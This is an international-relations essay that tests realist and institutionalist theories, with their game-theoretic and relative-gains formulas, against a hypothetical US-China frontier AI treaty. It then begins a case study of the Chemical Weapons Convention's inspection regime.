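# Realist and institutionalist predictions for AI agreements, tested against the chemical, biological and missile regimes

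## Three theories of when rival states cooperate

One of the oldest questions in international relations is why governments that distrust each other sometimes agree to limit their weapons, admit foreign inspectors and comply with the agreement, and why they often do none of these things. The question now arises with artificial intelligence. The United States and China each have reasons to want limits on the most capable systems, but also reasons to fear being the only one to observe them.

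Much of the scholarly debate is among three theories, all of which treat the state as a single self-interested actor and assume anarchy, meaning that there is no world government. Offensive realists hold that great powers seek as much relative power as they can get, because they can never be sure of others' intentions. Defensive realists hold that states seek security rather than maximum power, so restraint can be the safer choice under some conditions. Liberal institutionalists hold that states can still cooperate when institutions supply information and make promises credible.

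### Anarchy, promises and fear

Anarchy here means the absence of any authority above states that could enforce their agreements, not disorder. A firm that breaks a contract may face a court backed by police, but a government that breaks a treaty faces only what other governments choose to do about it. States therefore cannot guarantee their own promises, as Oye (1985) observes in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, and the mere possibility of a breach can block a deal that would benefit everyone. Yet arms control, arms races, tariff truces and trade wars have all occurred under anarchy, so anarchy alone cannot explain why states cooperate in some cases and not in others.

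The prisoner's dilemma, a model from game theory, shows why two states that have promised to limit a weapon can both end up building it. Each state's first choice is to build while the other abstains, its second is for both to abstain, its third is for both to build, and its last is to abstain while the other builds. Each does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build, even though both would be better off if neither did.

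Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, compares this with the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters who hold their posts catch a stag, but one who runs after a rabbit ruins the hunt for the rest. Every player's first choice is joint restraint, which breaks down only when players doubt one another. If the worst outcome is for both sides to abandon restraint, the game becomes Chicken, in which each player tries to frighten the other into giving way. The rankings below show one side's preferences, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

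| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| We break it, they keep it | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both break it | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| We keep it, they break it | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Officials have reasoned in much this way without game theory. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money and end up in the same position as before. The memorandum recommended building. Its author never mentioned that neither side might build, which would have been cheaper than both building and no more dangerous.

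Such calculations stem from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. Bars on a house's windows don't threaten the neighbours, but the navy Britain needed before the First World War to protect its shipping could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet, British ministers saw it as a threat, often overlooking that the Royal Navy had long threatened German colonies and trade. Jervis found the same oversight in the United States Senate in 1949, when Senator Tom Connally compared the NATO treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. A government that thinks like this will read every foreign objection to its arms as proof of hostile plans.

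States also care how the gains from a deal are divided. A state's absolute gains are what it gets from the deal, and its relative gains are how much more or less it gets than its rival. Suppose a technology pact would add 3 per cent to one country's output and 6 per cent to its rival's. The first country would sign if it considered only absolute gains, but it would hesitate if it thought it might one day have to fight the rival, because the rival could use its larger gain to build weapons.

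### Offensive realism

In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, argues from five assumptions that the world is competitive. The international system is anarchic. Every state has some offensive military capability. No state can be certain of another's intentions, which may change. States want above all to survive. They think strategically about how to survive, though they sometimes miscalculate.

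Mearsheimer argues that these assumptions make states aggressive only in combination. The wish to survive, for example, is defensive on its own. But a prudent state fears others that can harm it and might want to, and that fear never becomes trivial. With no higher authority to rescue it, the state must provide for its own survival and treat its alliances as temporary. Since the strongest state is the safest, each tries to increase its power relative to the others, with hegemony as the ideal result.

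Mearsheimer names two obstacles to cooperation between states. One is concern about relative gains, because a state wants to do better than its partner in any agreement, or at least no worse. The other is cheating. For the military case, he borrows the political scientist Charles Lipson's phrase "special peril of defection", since weapons can shift the military balance so fast that a cheater may be able to inflict a decisive defeat before the victim recovers.

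Both offensive and defensive realists expect states to worry about relative gains. The standard source on the subject is Joseph Grieco's 1988 article *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, which also put the worry into a formula. Mearsheimer classes Grieco as a defensive realist, along with Kenneth Waltz and Jack Snyder, and says these writers think states mainly want to maintain the existing balance of power rather than maximise their share of power. A state that only wants to keep its place has good reason to ask whether a treaty will let a rival overtake it. So when a government turns down an agreement because the other side would gain more, the refusal is evidence for realism in general, not for the offensive version in particular.

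Offensive realists do expect some agreements. Mearsheimer concedes that rivals as well as allies cooperate, through deals that "roughly reflect the distribution of power" and satisfy concerns about cheating. His example is the arms control agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed during the Cold War. A treaty between enemies therefore does not refute his theory, but it would be much harder to explain a treaty that left a great power weaker against its main rival and had no strong means of catching violations. The concession also risks making the theory hard to refute, since almost any treaty can look like a reflection of power after it is signed.

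In this theory, institutions have little influence of their own. Mearsheimer defines them as sets of rules for how states should cooperate and compete, and he uses "institution" interchangeably with "regime", a set of agreed rules in one field, with or without a treaty or an organisation. He argues that the most powerful states write the rules to keep or enlarge their share of power. He accepts that NATO helped to prevent a third world war, but only as an American instrument, and he attributes the peace mainly to the balance of power. His view has not softened. The magazine India's World, summarising Mearsheimer (2026), quotes him as writing in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete".

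### Defensive realism

Defensive realists agree that states live in anarchy and fear one another. But they deny that gaining more power is always the safest response, because the security dilemma can be mild or severe depending on conditions.

Jervis starts with how much harm a state would suffer if a rival cheated. A state that could survive the cheating can wait to see what its rival does, but one that a single surprise could destroy has to react to the first ambiguous sign. When American officials debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country could safely survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. Jervis argues that cooperation is easiest when being cheated would do a state little harm but the collapse of the whole arrangement would do it great harm in the long run.

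How much a victim suffers depends largely on the offence-defence balance, that is, whether the technology and geography of the day make attacking or defending easier. One of Jervis's two questions about this balance is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attack. If half a dollar is enough, a rival's extra $100 million calls for $50 million in reply, which calls for at most $25 million in return, and the race dies out at a total of about $200 million. If the offset costs a dollar and a half, the replies rise to $150 million, then $225 million, and keep growing.

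The other question is whether it pays to strike first. If it does, a crisis can push two states that both want peace into war. European leaders in 1914 believed that the attacker had the advantage, so they hurried, but trenches and machine guns turned out to favour the defender. The episode illustrates the theory and also exposes a weakness in it, because the leaders acted on what they believed about the balance between attack and defence. Jervis could not say whether the conventional weapons of the 1970s favoured attack or defence. He was more confident about nuclear weapons, which he thought had much the same effect as a strong defence, because an attacker who can expect destruction in return gains nothing by attacking, and neither side needs to match every increase in the other's arsenal.

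His second variable is whether weapons that protect a state can be told apart from weapons that threaten others. If they can, peaceful states can recognise one another, an aggressor's preparations give warning, and negotiators can easily see which weapons to ban. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga doubted that anyone could draw the line, since a weapon's character depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis grants that in many cases it cannot be drawn. But most delegations at the interwar disarmament conferences could agree that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were particularly useful to an attacker, and a fortress cannot be used to invade a neighbour. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

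| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous; Europe before 1914 comes close | A security dilemma, but states' security needs may be compatible; closest to most of history |
| **Offensive and defensive postures differ** | No security dilemma; aggression remains possible, but with warning | Doubly stable |

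The Washington naval agreements of 1922 are one of his few examples of a treaty that made both sides more secure at once. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Neither could then easily wage war on the other across the ocean. The treaty also fits offensive realism, since the three-to-five ratio looks very much like a reflection of power. The promise about the islands fits less well, because the stronger party gave up a means of reaching its rival.

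Charles Glaser, a leading defensive realist, argued in *Realists as Optimists: Cooperation as Self-Help* (1994–95) that self-help requires a state to look after itself but not necessarily to compete. In his view, other realists had weighed the risk that a partner would cheat but neglected the risks of an arms race, which a state may lose, or may win only to face a frightened and more dangerous rival. *Structural Realism in a more complex world* (Glaser 2003) therefore lists restraint in building forces, along with arms racing and international institutions, among the means a rational state should compare. Restraint is the better form of self-help when the harm a cheater could do before being discovered is smaller than the expected harm from racing. Where defence has the advantage, a cheater can do little harm before it is caught.

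Glaser (2012) stresses that power alone cannot settle the comparison, because distance, water and the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons can protect a state from a much richer one. Beliefs about motives also matter. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) distinguishes a greedy state, for which the usual prescription is deterrence, from an insecure state, which the same measures may frighten into arming further. In practice, a government has to decide which kind it faces before it has the evidence.

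Mearsheimer objected that the theory in Glaser's 2010 book, *Rational Theory of International Politics*, is normative, in that it sets out what states ought to do and does not explain what they have done. He also does not find the offence-defence balance a useful concept. If he is right about the balance, defensive realists lose the variable they use to distinguish times for restraint from times for competition.

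Jervis, a defensive realist, writes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that the fundamental postulate of arms control is that hostile states almost always share important interests in military policy, above all in avoiding a war that neither wants. He adds that the great progress in arms control coincided with Mikhail Gorbachev's liberalisation of the Soviet Union, and that domestic change seems to have driven it more than technology, ingenuity or shifts in power. This is another difficulty for both kinds of realist, whose explanations leave out domestic politics.

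### Liberal institutionalism

In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995), Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin reply to Mearsheimer. They agree with him that states are rational egoists, that nobody can enforce agreements from above, and that states cooperate only where they have significant interests in common. Given such interests, they argue, institutions can supply information, make agreements easier to reach and run, and make commitments more credible. Institutions also help states settle on one of several possible agreements and support reciprocity, in which states answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection.

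The arithmetic of a repeated prisoner's dilemma makes clear why information carries so much weight. Let a state earn *T* in each round in which it cheats a partner who still cooperates, *R* when both cooperate and *P* when both defect, and let it value each round at a fraction *d* of the one before. Suppose the partner takes *k* rounds to notice the cheating and then stops cooperating for good. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

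*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *d* = 0.8, the right-hand side is one half. If discovery takes three rounds, the left-hand side is 0.51 and the agreement holds. If it takes four, the left-hand side is 0.41 and cheating is the better choice. Only the speed of detection has changed, not either state's trustworthiness. Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, speeds up detection. Jervis makes the same point without the algebra, and adds that states can split one large transaction into many small ones, so that no single betrayal gains the cheater much.

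This calculation assumes that there will be a next round. If undetected cheating can end in a decisive military defeat, the victim may never get the chance to punish it, so Mearsheimer doubts that a theory built on trade can be extended to security. He wrote that liberal institutionalism largely ignores security and applies mainly to economic and environmental affairs. Lipson, an institutionalist, had also judged the prospects for cooperation poorer in security than in economics.

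Keohane and Martin reject the exemption. Realists advise states to assume the worst because they cannot know what others intend, but a state that plans for the worst gives up possible benefits. Better information would let it plan less pessimistically. Realists have always valued intelligence about rivals, so they ought to value an institution that provides some. The logic is hard to fault, but it leaves open whether states will let an institution collect the information that matters most when that information concerns their own weapons.

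Keohane and Martin argue that the importance of relative gains depends largely on the number of major powers and on whether offence or defence has the advantage, the variable Jervis also uses. They cite Duncan Snidal's finding that relative gains are unlikely to impede cooperation much when the absolute gains are substantial or when more than two states are involved. Institutions can also ease concern about relative gains, for instance by disclosing what each member of an alliance spends on its forces. Keohane and Martin concede that institutions will not be significant when two states' interests conflict completely.

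Keohane and Martin also point to Mearsheimer's 1990 forecasts that NATO would probably not outlast the Soviet threat and that the European Community would grow weaker. Five years later, both were taking in new members. Keohane and Martin ask why major governments would put money and reputation into institutions that make no difference. Mearsheimer had attributed this investment to the American dislike of realism, an odd explanation from someone who thinks that states calculate their interests coldly. But the growth of an institution does not prove that it changes what its members do, and Keohane and Martin acknowledge that empirical work on the question was at an early stage. They defend the limited claim that, with power and interests held constant, it matters whether an institution exists.

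Glaser thinks the quarrel between realists and institutionalists is exaggerated. He argues that a state that seeks security will build an institution when that is the best means available. His example is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up under their 1972 treaty on missile defences to handle compliance disputes. He does not credit institutions with an independent effect, because he thinks they reflect states' interests and the constraints states face. He proposes to judge each institution against the best policy the state could have followed without it. Without that comparison, an analyst may credit the institution with restraint that the states would have shown anyway.

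## What each theory predicts for an AI agreement

The main statements of the three theories are older than any serious proposal to limit AI, and their examples are mostly navies, nuclear weapons and trade. To draw predictions about AI from them, suppose that the United States and China are considering a treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. Six questions cover most of what the theorists would disagree about:

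1. Who joins?
2. What does the agreement restrict?
3. How much inspection do the members accept?
4. What exemptions do great powers keep?
5. What happens after a proven violation?
6. Does the agreement survive a shift in power?

A theorist has already answered some of these questions for rivals in general, and only the application to AI is new. Other answers are inferences from a theory's premises, and the theory's supporters might dispute these inferences. The table of predictions below marks each answer as stated or inferred.

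### When the rival gains more

A state deciding whether to join will look at its own gain and, to some degree, at its rival's. Grieco turned this into a formula in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), where he argued that institutionalists had misunderstood how anarchy discourages states from cooperating. If *V* is what the state gains from a deal, *W* what its rival gains and *k* the state's sensitivity to the gap, the deal is worth

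*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*).

The state joins if *U* is above zero. If an AI agreement would bring one state 3 and its rival 5, then *U* = 3 − 2*k*, and the state joins only if *k* is below 1.5. It accepts the smaller share when *k* is 1 but refuses when *k* is 2, even though the deal would leave it better off in absolute terms.

The rival must also accept the deal, which limits how unequal the gains can be. If both sides have the same *k*, neither can gain more than 1 + 1/*k* times as much as the other. That limit is five times when *k* is 0.25, twice when *k* is 1, and 1.25 times when *k* is 4. Very suspicious rivals can therefore agree only on nearly equal gains, which leave the gap between them roughly unchanged. This is close to Mearsheimer's remark that deals between rivals reflect the distribution of power.

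Grieco's formula is milder than his verbal rule, which says that a state will decline, leave or sharply limit its commitment to an arrangement if it believes that its partners are gaining relatively more. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout 1992) applies both to a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other. The first state refuses under the verbal rule but joins under the formula with *k* at 0.7, because the deal is then worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to it. This difference matters greatly for testing the theory, since almost any treaty with unequal gains would refute the verbal rule, while the formula can accommodate the same treaty with a suitable *k*.

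Lieshout also objected that Grieco had left out the status quo. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will accept an ally that gains far more from the alliance than it does. In the AI case, the alternative to a treaty is probably a race. The state with *k* at 2 refused the 3-to-5 deal, which it valued at −1. If it expects to lose 2 in a race while its rival gains 1, the race is worth −2 − 2 × 3 = −8, and the treaty is much better. If it expects to gain 4 while its rival gains nothing, the race is worth 12. So a government that is confident of winning has the strongest reason to stay out, and two confident governments will not sign even if one of them is mistaken.

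Much depends on *k*, which Grieco thought was above zero even between allies, and higher when the partner is a long-standing adversary, when the issue is security and when gains convert easily into power. All three conditions would raise it in an AI agreement between the United States and China. An offensive realist would always set it high, since any partner may later attack. For a defensive realist it should vary with the offence-defence balance, because a rival's extra gain is less alarming when it doesn't make a successful attack possible. Keohane and Martin's view of relative gains depends partly on the same balance, so defensive realists and institutionalists set *k* in much the same way. If they disagree, it is about whether an institution can reduce a state's uncertainty about *V* and *W*.

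Keohane and Martin also rely on Snidal's finding (1991) that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. Averaging Grieco's gap over all rivals shows why. Suppose the two states in the example sign, while a third power stays out and gains nothing. The first state falls 2 behind its partner but moves 3 ahead of the outsider. On average the gap is now half a point in its favour, so it joins however high its *k*. Grieco disputed Snidal's assumptions, and Snidal answered in 1993 with a further proof that did not need them. If the United States and China are the only powers that matter at the frontier, his result gives little reason for optimism, because relative gains hinder cooperation most when there are only two states.

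Adding members creates a different difficulty, because countries can benefit from others' restraint without joining. *A Theory of International Co-operation* proves that, in one version of the many-player prisoner's dilemma, only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing treaty. Depending on the problem, the limit may be below three or as high as 200, but it is that high only when the gains from cooperating are small. If the gains from limiting frontier AI are large, even an institutionalist should expect a small club before a universal treaty.

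Powell (1991) did not use *k*. The states in his model want only absolute gains, and a rival's larger gain worries them only if the rival could later use it against them. That depends on the cost of using force. Suppose two states share something worth 100 equally, and a technological lead raises one side's chance of winning a war for all of it from 50 to 60 per cent. If the war would cost that side 30, fighting is worth 60 − 30 = 30, less than the 50 it already has, and the lead is harmless. If the war would cost only 5, fighting is worth 55, and its rival has reason to worry. Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), points out that Powell argues from the costs of war and not from the offence-defence balance, though the two lead to similar advice. For AI, the question is whether a lead would make the costs of attacking low, for instance by letting one side disable the other's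 forces before they could reply.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay on Powell's work, adds that when two sides divide a good, a larger share for one always means a smaller share for the other. When India accepts the status quo in its dispute with China, China keeps what it holds and India gets less than it wanted, even if goodwill follows. An AI agreement might involve both absolute and relative gains. A shared rule against a dangerous practice could make both sides safer, but to limit how many advanced chips each may own, they would have to settle who gets more.

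### When cheating pays

A state that joins may still cheat in secret. Let *p* be the chance that others detect the violation, *G* the gain if they don't, and *L* the loss to the cheater if they do. Cheating pays, on average, if

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*.

To deter it, the chance of detection must therefore be at least *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* is 50, that is one-sixth when *G* is 10, two-thirds when *G* is 100, and about 95 per cent when *G* is 1,000. The same inspectors could be more than adequate for one treaty and nearly useless for another.

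In the AI case, *G* depends on whether a lead is decisive. If a secretly trained model a few months ahead of the rest would bring only better software and somewhat better intelligence analysis, *G* is modest, and patchy inspection may be enough. The gain would be enormous if the model could neutralise a rival's nuclear forces, or speed up the building of its successors so much that nobody could catch up. The agreement would then be vulnerable to breakout, in which a state leaves or secretly violates an agreement to gain a lead before others can respond. A decisive lead would also shrink *L*, because the losers could do little to punish the winner. With *G* at 100 and *L* down to 5, the required chance of detection rises from two-thirds to 95 per cent. Detection must also come before the lead becomes decisive, because after that it is too late to respond effectively.

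This puts into symbols a claim Jervis made in 1978, that cooperation is more likely when states have little to gain from exploiting others. It also makes the disagreement between Mearsheimer and the institutionalists more precise. Mearsheimer's "special peril" of military cheating is a very large *G*. Institutionalists rely on *p*, which inspectors can raise, and on *L*. Jervis's list of the functions of institutions, in *Theories of International Relations*, includes making trade-offs among issues easier and making it clear whether states have kept their commitments, so that reputations suffer when they have not. A cheater might then lose trade or standing as well as the treaty. Doubling *L* from 50 to 100 in the first example would lower the required chance of detection from two-thirds to a half, but no plausible loss of reputation would offset a *G* of 1,000.

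The state that might be cheated faces its own calculation. Glaser's comparison between the risks of a treaty and the risks of a race, put into symbols, is that joining is the better choice when

*q*(1 − *p*)*H* < *R*,

where *q* is the chance that the rival will try to cheat, *H* the harm from cheating that goes undetected, and *R* the expected harm from racing. Suppose *H* is 100, *R* is 20 and inspectors would catch two violations out of three. A government that takes cheating for granted sets *q* at 1, expects a harm of 33 and stays out. One that puts the chance of cheating at 40 per cent expects a harm of 13 and joins. The more suspicious government would join only if *p* were above 80 per cent.

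This is probably the clearest difference between the two kinds of realist. According to Jervis, offensive realists plan for the worst case, which defensive realists consider expensive and provocative. The value of *q* depends on what a government believes about its rival's motives, and *The Security Dilemma Revisited* warns that this belief can also change the government's preferences. A state that wants only security normally has Stag Hunt preferences, with joint restraint as its first choice. If it thinks its rival is greedy, expansion starts to look useful for its own safety, and its preferences become those of the prisoner's dilemma. Some of Glaser's colleagues in game theory objected that a player's payoffs should not change with its opponent. Whether or not they are right about the modelling, a government that has come to see its rival as greedy will be harder to bring into a treaty.

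### The six answers

The two calculations mostly determine who joins and how much inspection members accept. Inspection also involves a transparency-security trade-off, because checks thorough enough to show compliance may reveal secrets that a rival can exploit. An offensive realist should expect a great power to fear this exposure most, and so to demand access to others' laboratories while refusing access to its own.

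The theories differ on what an AI agreement would restrict. If the strongest states write the rules to suit themselves, as Mearsheimer holds, an agreement should weigh most heavily on states that have not yet built frontier models. A defensive realist would instead expect limits on weapons that help an attacker more than a defender and that outsiders can recognise. General AI models fit this description badly because they are dual-use, with both civilian and military uses, and a model that finds flaws in a rival's software can also help its owner repair its own. Defensive realists might therefore expect limits on particular uses, such as letting AI order a nuclear launch. Institutionalists care most about whether members can check the rule. That points towards limits on compute, the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models, because compute is easier to measure than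 a model's abilities.

The theorists say less about exemptions. An offensive realist would expect great powers to keep their military programmes out of any agreement, since no prudent government rests its survival on a promise that nobody can enforce. A defensive realist could tolerate exemptions for systems that protect a state without threatening its neighbours, if outsiders could identify those systems. Institutionalists can accept some inequality to get powerful states to join, but they need the exemptions in writing, because states cannot respond to a defection in kind unless they know what counts as one.

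After a proven violation, an offensive realist would expect each government to do whatever suits its own position, which usually means that only weak violators are punished. A defensive realist would say that the victim can safely protest and wait if the violation changes little, but should rearm at once if it threatens to give the violator a decisive lead. Institutionalists rely mainly on reciprocity, which requires a response in proportion to the violation. An institution can help by establishing what happened, so that the response does not look like a fresh violation.

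The balance of power can also shift after an agreement is made. In a later model, Powell (1996) found that the probability of war depends on the disparity between the status quo and the distribution of power. When the disparity is small, neither side can gain enough by force to cover the costs of fighting. In the earlier example of two states dividing something worth 100 equally, neither would attack until its chance of winning rose above 80 per cent if war cost 30, or above 55 per cent if war cost 5. An AI treaty could thus survive a considerable shift in power if fighting remained costly. Institutionalists expect agreements to be more durable. Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that the West's open economic order had needed American power to begin, but that institutions and the interests around them could maintain it as that power eroded. Jervis, who recounts the argument, thinks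 it much less clear that institutions can soften deep conflicts of interest.

| Question | Offensive realism | Defensive realism | Liberal institutionalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who joins?** | Great powers, if the terms roughly match their relative power (stated by Mearsheimer). A leader that expects to win the race stays out (inferred). | States for which racing is more dangerous than a partner's cheating (stated by Glaser). | States with significant common interests (stated by Keohane and Martin), starting with a small group (inferred). |
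| **What does it restrict?** | Mainly what weaker states could build (inferred from Mearsheimer's view of who writes the rules). | Weapons that favour attack and that outsiders can recognise (stated by Jervis). For AI, particular uses more than general models (inferred). | Whatever members can check, such as large amounts of compute (inferred). |
| **How much inspection?** | Very little of a great power's own best systems (inferred). | Enough to catch cheating before it does serious harm, so less where defence has the advantage (inferred from Glaser). | A good deal, because states value information about each other (stated by Keohane and Martin in general, inferred for AI laboratories). |
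| **What exemptions?** | Broad ones, covering military programmes (inferred). | Those that protect a state without threatening others (inferred). | Limited ones, in writing (inferred). |
| **What follows a violation?** | Each state acts alone, and strong violators escape (inferred). | A response in proportion to the danger, up to rearmament (inferred). | Reciprocity (stated by Keohane and Martin), with the institution establishing the facts (inferred). |
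| **Does it survive a shift in power?** | No. The rising state demands new terms or leaves (inferred). | Yes, while attack remains costly (inferred, with support from Powell). | Yes, for some time (stated by Keohane for economic institutions, inferred for AI). |

Only seven of the eighteen boxes contain a theorist's stated answer, counting Keohane and Martin on inspection and Keohane on economic institutions. The offensive realist column relies most on inference, so a wrong prediction there might show only that the inference was poor.

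### Which outcomes would separate the theories

Counting agreements will not settle the dispute. Jervis argued in a 1999 article, reprinted as *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation* (2003), that realists and institutionalists differ mainly over how much possible cooperation states have left unrealised, not over how much cooperation there is. Institutionalists think that states miss many agreements that would benefit all of them, for lack of information or credible promises. Realists, and offensive realists above all, think that where states have failed to agree, their interests usually did conflict. The absence of an AI treaty would therefore be consistent with either theory. More useful evidence would be a draft treaty that both sides said they wanted, that failed over verification, and that they agreed to once somebody had devised a better way to inspect.

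All three theories can explain several of the likely outcomes after the event. If the talks fail, an offensive realist can point to relative gains, a defensive realist to the advantage of attack over defence, and an institutionalist to a lack of common interests. A vague pledge without inspectors would also fit all three, since a great power gives up nothing by signing it, two secure states may need nothing more, and it could be a first step towards an institution. Exemptions for great powers wouldn't distinguish the theories either, unless their breadth was unusual.

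The boundaries between the theories are disputed. Legro and Moravcsik (1999), in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, argue that a school of thought is useful only if its core assumptions are coherent and distinguish it from its competitors. Traditional realists explained events by the distribution of material power. Many recent ones, including defensive realists, turn to states' preferences, beliefs or institutions when power fails to explain a case. Legro and Moravcsik call the result "minimal realism", because its core contains little except anarchy and rationality, which institutionalists also assume. They want realists to return to a narrower theory centred on conflict and material power. On this view, defensive realists could not claim an AI treaty as evidence for their theory if it came about because Washington had changed its mind about Beijing's motives, or if it depended on good inspectors.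 The first would be evidence for a theory of beliefs and the second for institutionalism.

The criticism applies to Glaser's distinction between greedy and insecure states, which rests on motives and beliefs about them. It applies less to the offence-defence balance, which depends on technology and geography, even if leaders often misjudge it, as they did in 1914. It therefore seems fairest to credit defensive realism with an outcome only where the balance explains it. Defensive realism and institutionalism differ little in any case. Jervis argues that Keohane and Martin's theory departs from defensive realism only in supposing that institutions can develop "a life of their own", and then diverge from what the leading states want or change what those states want.

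Offensive realism is more clearly defined, but some critics say its conclusions don't follow from its assumptions. Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, notes that its five assumptions go no further than those of Waltz's defensive realism, so it is puzzling that the two theories reach opposite conclusions. Following the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner, Slenzok argues that the faulty step is from wanting hegemony to bidding for it, since a state may be safest as a hegemon and still be unwise to try to become one. Of the five bids Mearsheimer discusses, those of Napoleonic France, Wilhelmine Germany, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan failed, usually with the destruction of the state. The fifth, by the United States in its own hemisphere, succeeded against exceptionally weak neighbours.

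Slenzok thinks the theory can escape this objection only by treating survival as an absolute goal, for which a state would sacrifice anything else. Economists assume instead that people trade one scarce good against another, and Slenzok considers a state that never does so implausible, even utopian. If that is right, an offensive realist cannot infer that a great power will race for dominance in AI just because dominance would be desirable. The race might provoke a coalition or end in defeat, and the same five assumptions would then imply that a treaty is the better choice. Mearsheimer could answer that a decisive AI lead would change the odds of a bid for hegemony, but that also depends on how large *G* is.

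Slenzok also objects to all the theories that treat the state as a single actor, because officials and private groups may define the national interest to benefit themselves at everyone else's expense. Slenzok admits that the economic ideas behind this objection are more contestable than the rest, but it is easy to imagine a government rejecting a limit on AI because the companies that build the models had lobbied against it, and nothing in the three columns would predict that.

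Offensive realism would be seriously weakened if a great power that led in AI let foreign inspectors examine its most capable systems, accepted the same limits as its rival, and kept to them as the rival caught up. An agreement that the leader signed to preserve its lead would not count against the theory.

Defensive realism would have trouble explaining why two governments refused an agreement if they believed that an AI lead was not decisive and that they could detect violations in time. It would also have trouble explaining a poorly verified agreement between governments that believed the opposite. The evidence of these beliefs would have to come from military plans, budgets or intelligence assessments written before the negotiations, because an analyst who estimates *k* or *G* from the outcome can make the theory fit any outcome.

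Institutionalist theory would lose support if states with an evident common interest built a competent inspectorate and then behaved no better than similar states without one. It would lose more if the inspectors proved a serious violation and the other members did nothing. Better behavior among the inspected states would not by itself show that the inspectorate had an effect, because states that already intend to comply are the most likely to admit inspectors. The best evidence for an independent effect would come from comparing two agreements among the same states, on weapons of similar military value, where only one agreement had inspectors.

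## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention is one of the few arms control treaties that ban a whole class of weapon and also provide for inspections. Its members may not develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. The United States, Russia and China belong to both this convention and the 1972 treaty on biological weapons, which has no inspectors. Comparing the two treaties is therefore close to an ideal test of whether an inspectorate has an effect of its own.

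### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which followed the gas attacks of the First World War, prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. States could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate with them, so in practice the protocol was a promise not to use them first. The United States did not ratify it until 1975. Fear of retaliation probably did as much as the promise to keep gas off the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War.

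This arrangement offered little to a state that could not retaliate. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983, and in 1984 United Nations investigators confirmed that chemical weapons had been used. The Security Council condemned their use but imposed no sanctions. In March 1988 Iraqi forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed as many as 5,000 civilians. Diplomats in Geneva had discussed a full ban for years. The war gave them a reason to hurry, because a middling power had built a chemical arsenal largely from imported ingredients and equipment.

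The United States and the Soviet Union, which held the largest stocks of chemical weapons, moved first. On 1 June 1990 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an accord to stop production, begin destroying their stocks before 1993 and cut them to 5,000 tons each by the end of 2002. They also agreed to exchange data and allow on-site inspections. The accord never entered into force, but both governments had accepted inspection in principle. The United States had wanted to keep 2 per cent of its stock until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined the wider ban. Bush dropped that demand in May 1991 and gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons.

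Negotiators finished the text in 1992, and governments began signing it in Paris in January 1993. The convention entered into force on 29 April 1997 and now has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

### How verification works

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs the inspections and has a staff of roughly 500. All members meet once a year as the Conference of the States Parties, and an Executive Council of 41 members makes decisions between sessions.

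The ban is hard to define because many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses. Chlorine, for example, purifies water but can also kill people. The negotiators therefore defined chemical weapons by purpose. As WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains, any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as one, whether or not the treaty lists it. The lists, called schedules, are mainly for deciding where to inspect. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. A member may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses but pose a significant risk. Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, are made by industry in large quantities.

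Each new member has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Inspectors check the declaration on site, seal and count the weapons, and watch their destruction. Members declared 72,304 tonnes. India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC, divides this into 70,493 tonnes in the most dangerous category and 1,811 tonnes of less lethal weapons. It also lists 97 production plants in 14 states, of which members destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. Inspectors carried out 2,053 inspections at the destruction sites.

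The United States had destroyed the last declared stocks by July 2023. It and Russia had held more than nine-tenths of the total, and both missed the treaty's final deadline of 2012, Russia by five years and the United States by eleven. Some older weapons remain. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items that its forces abandoned in China, with inspectors checking the work.

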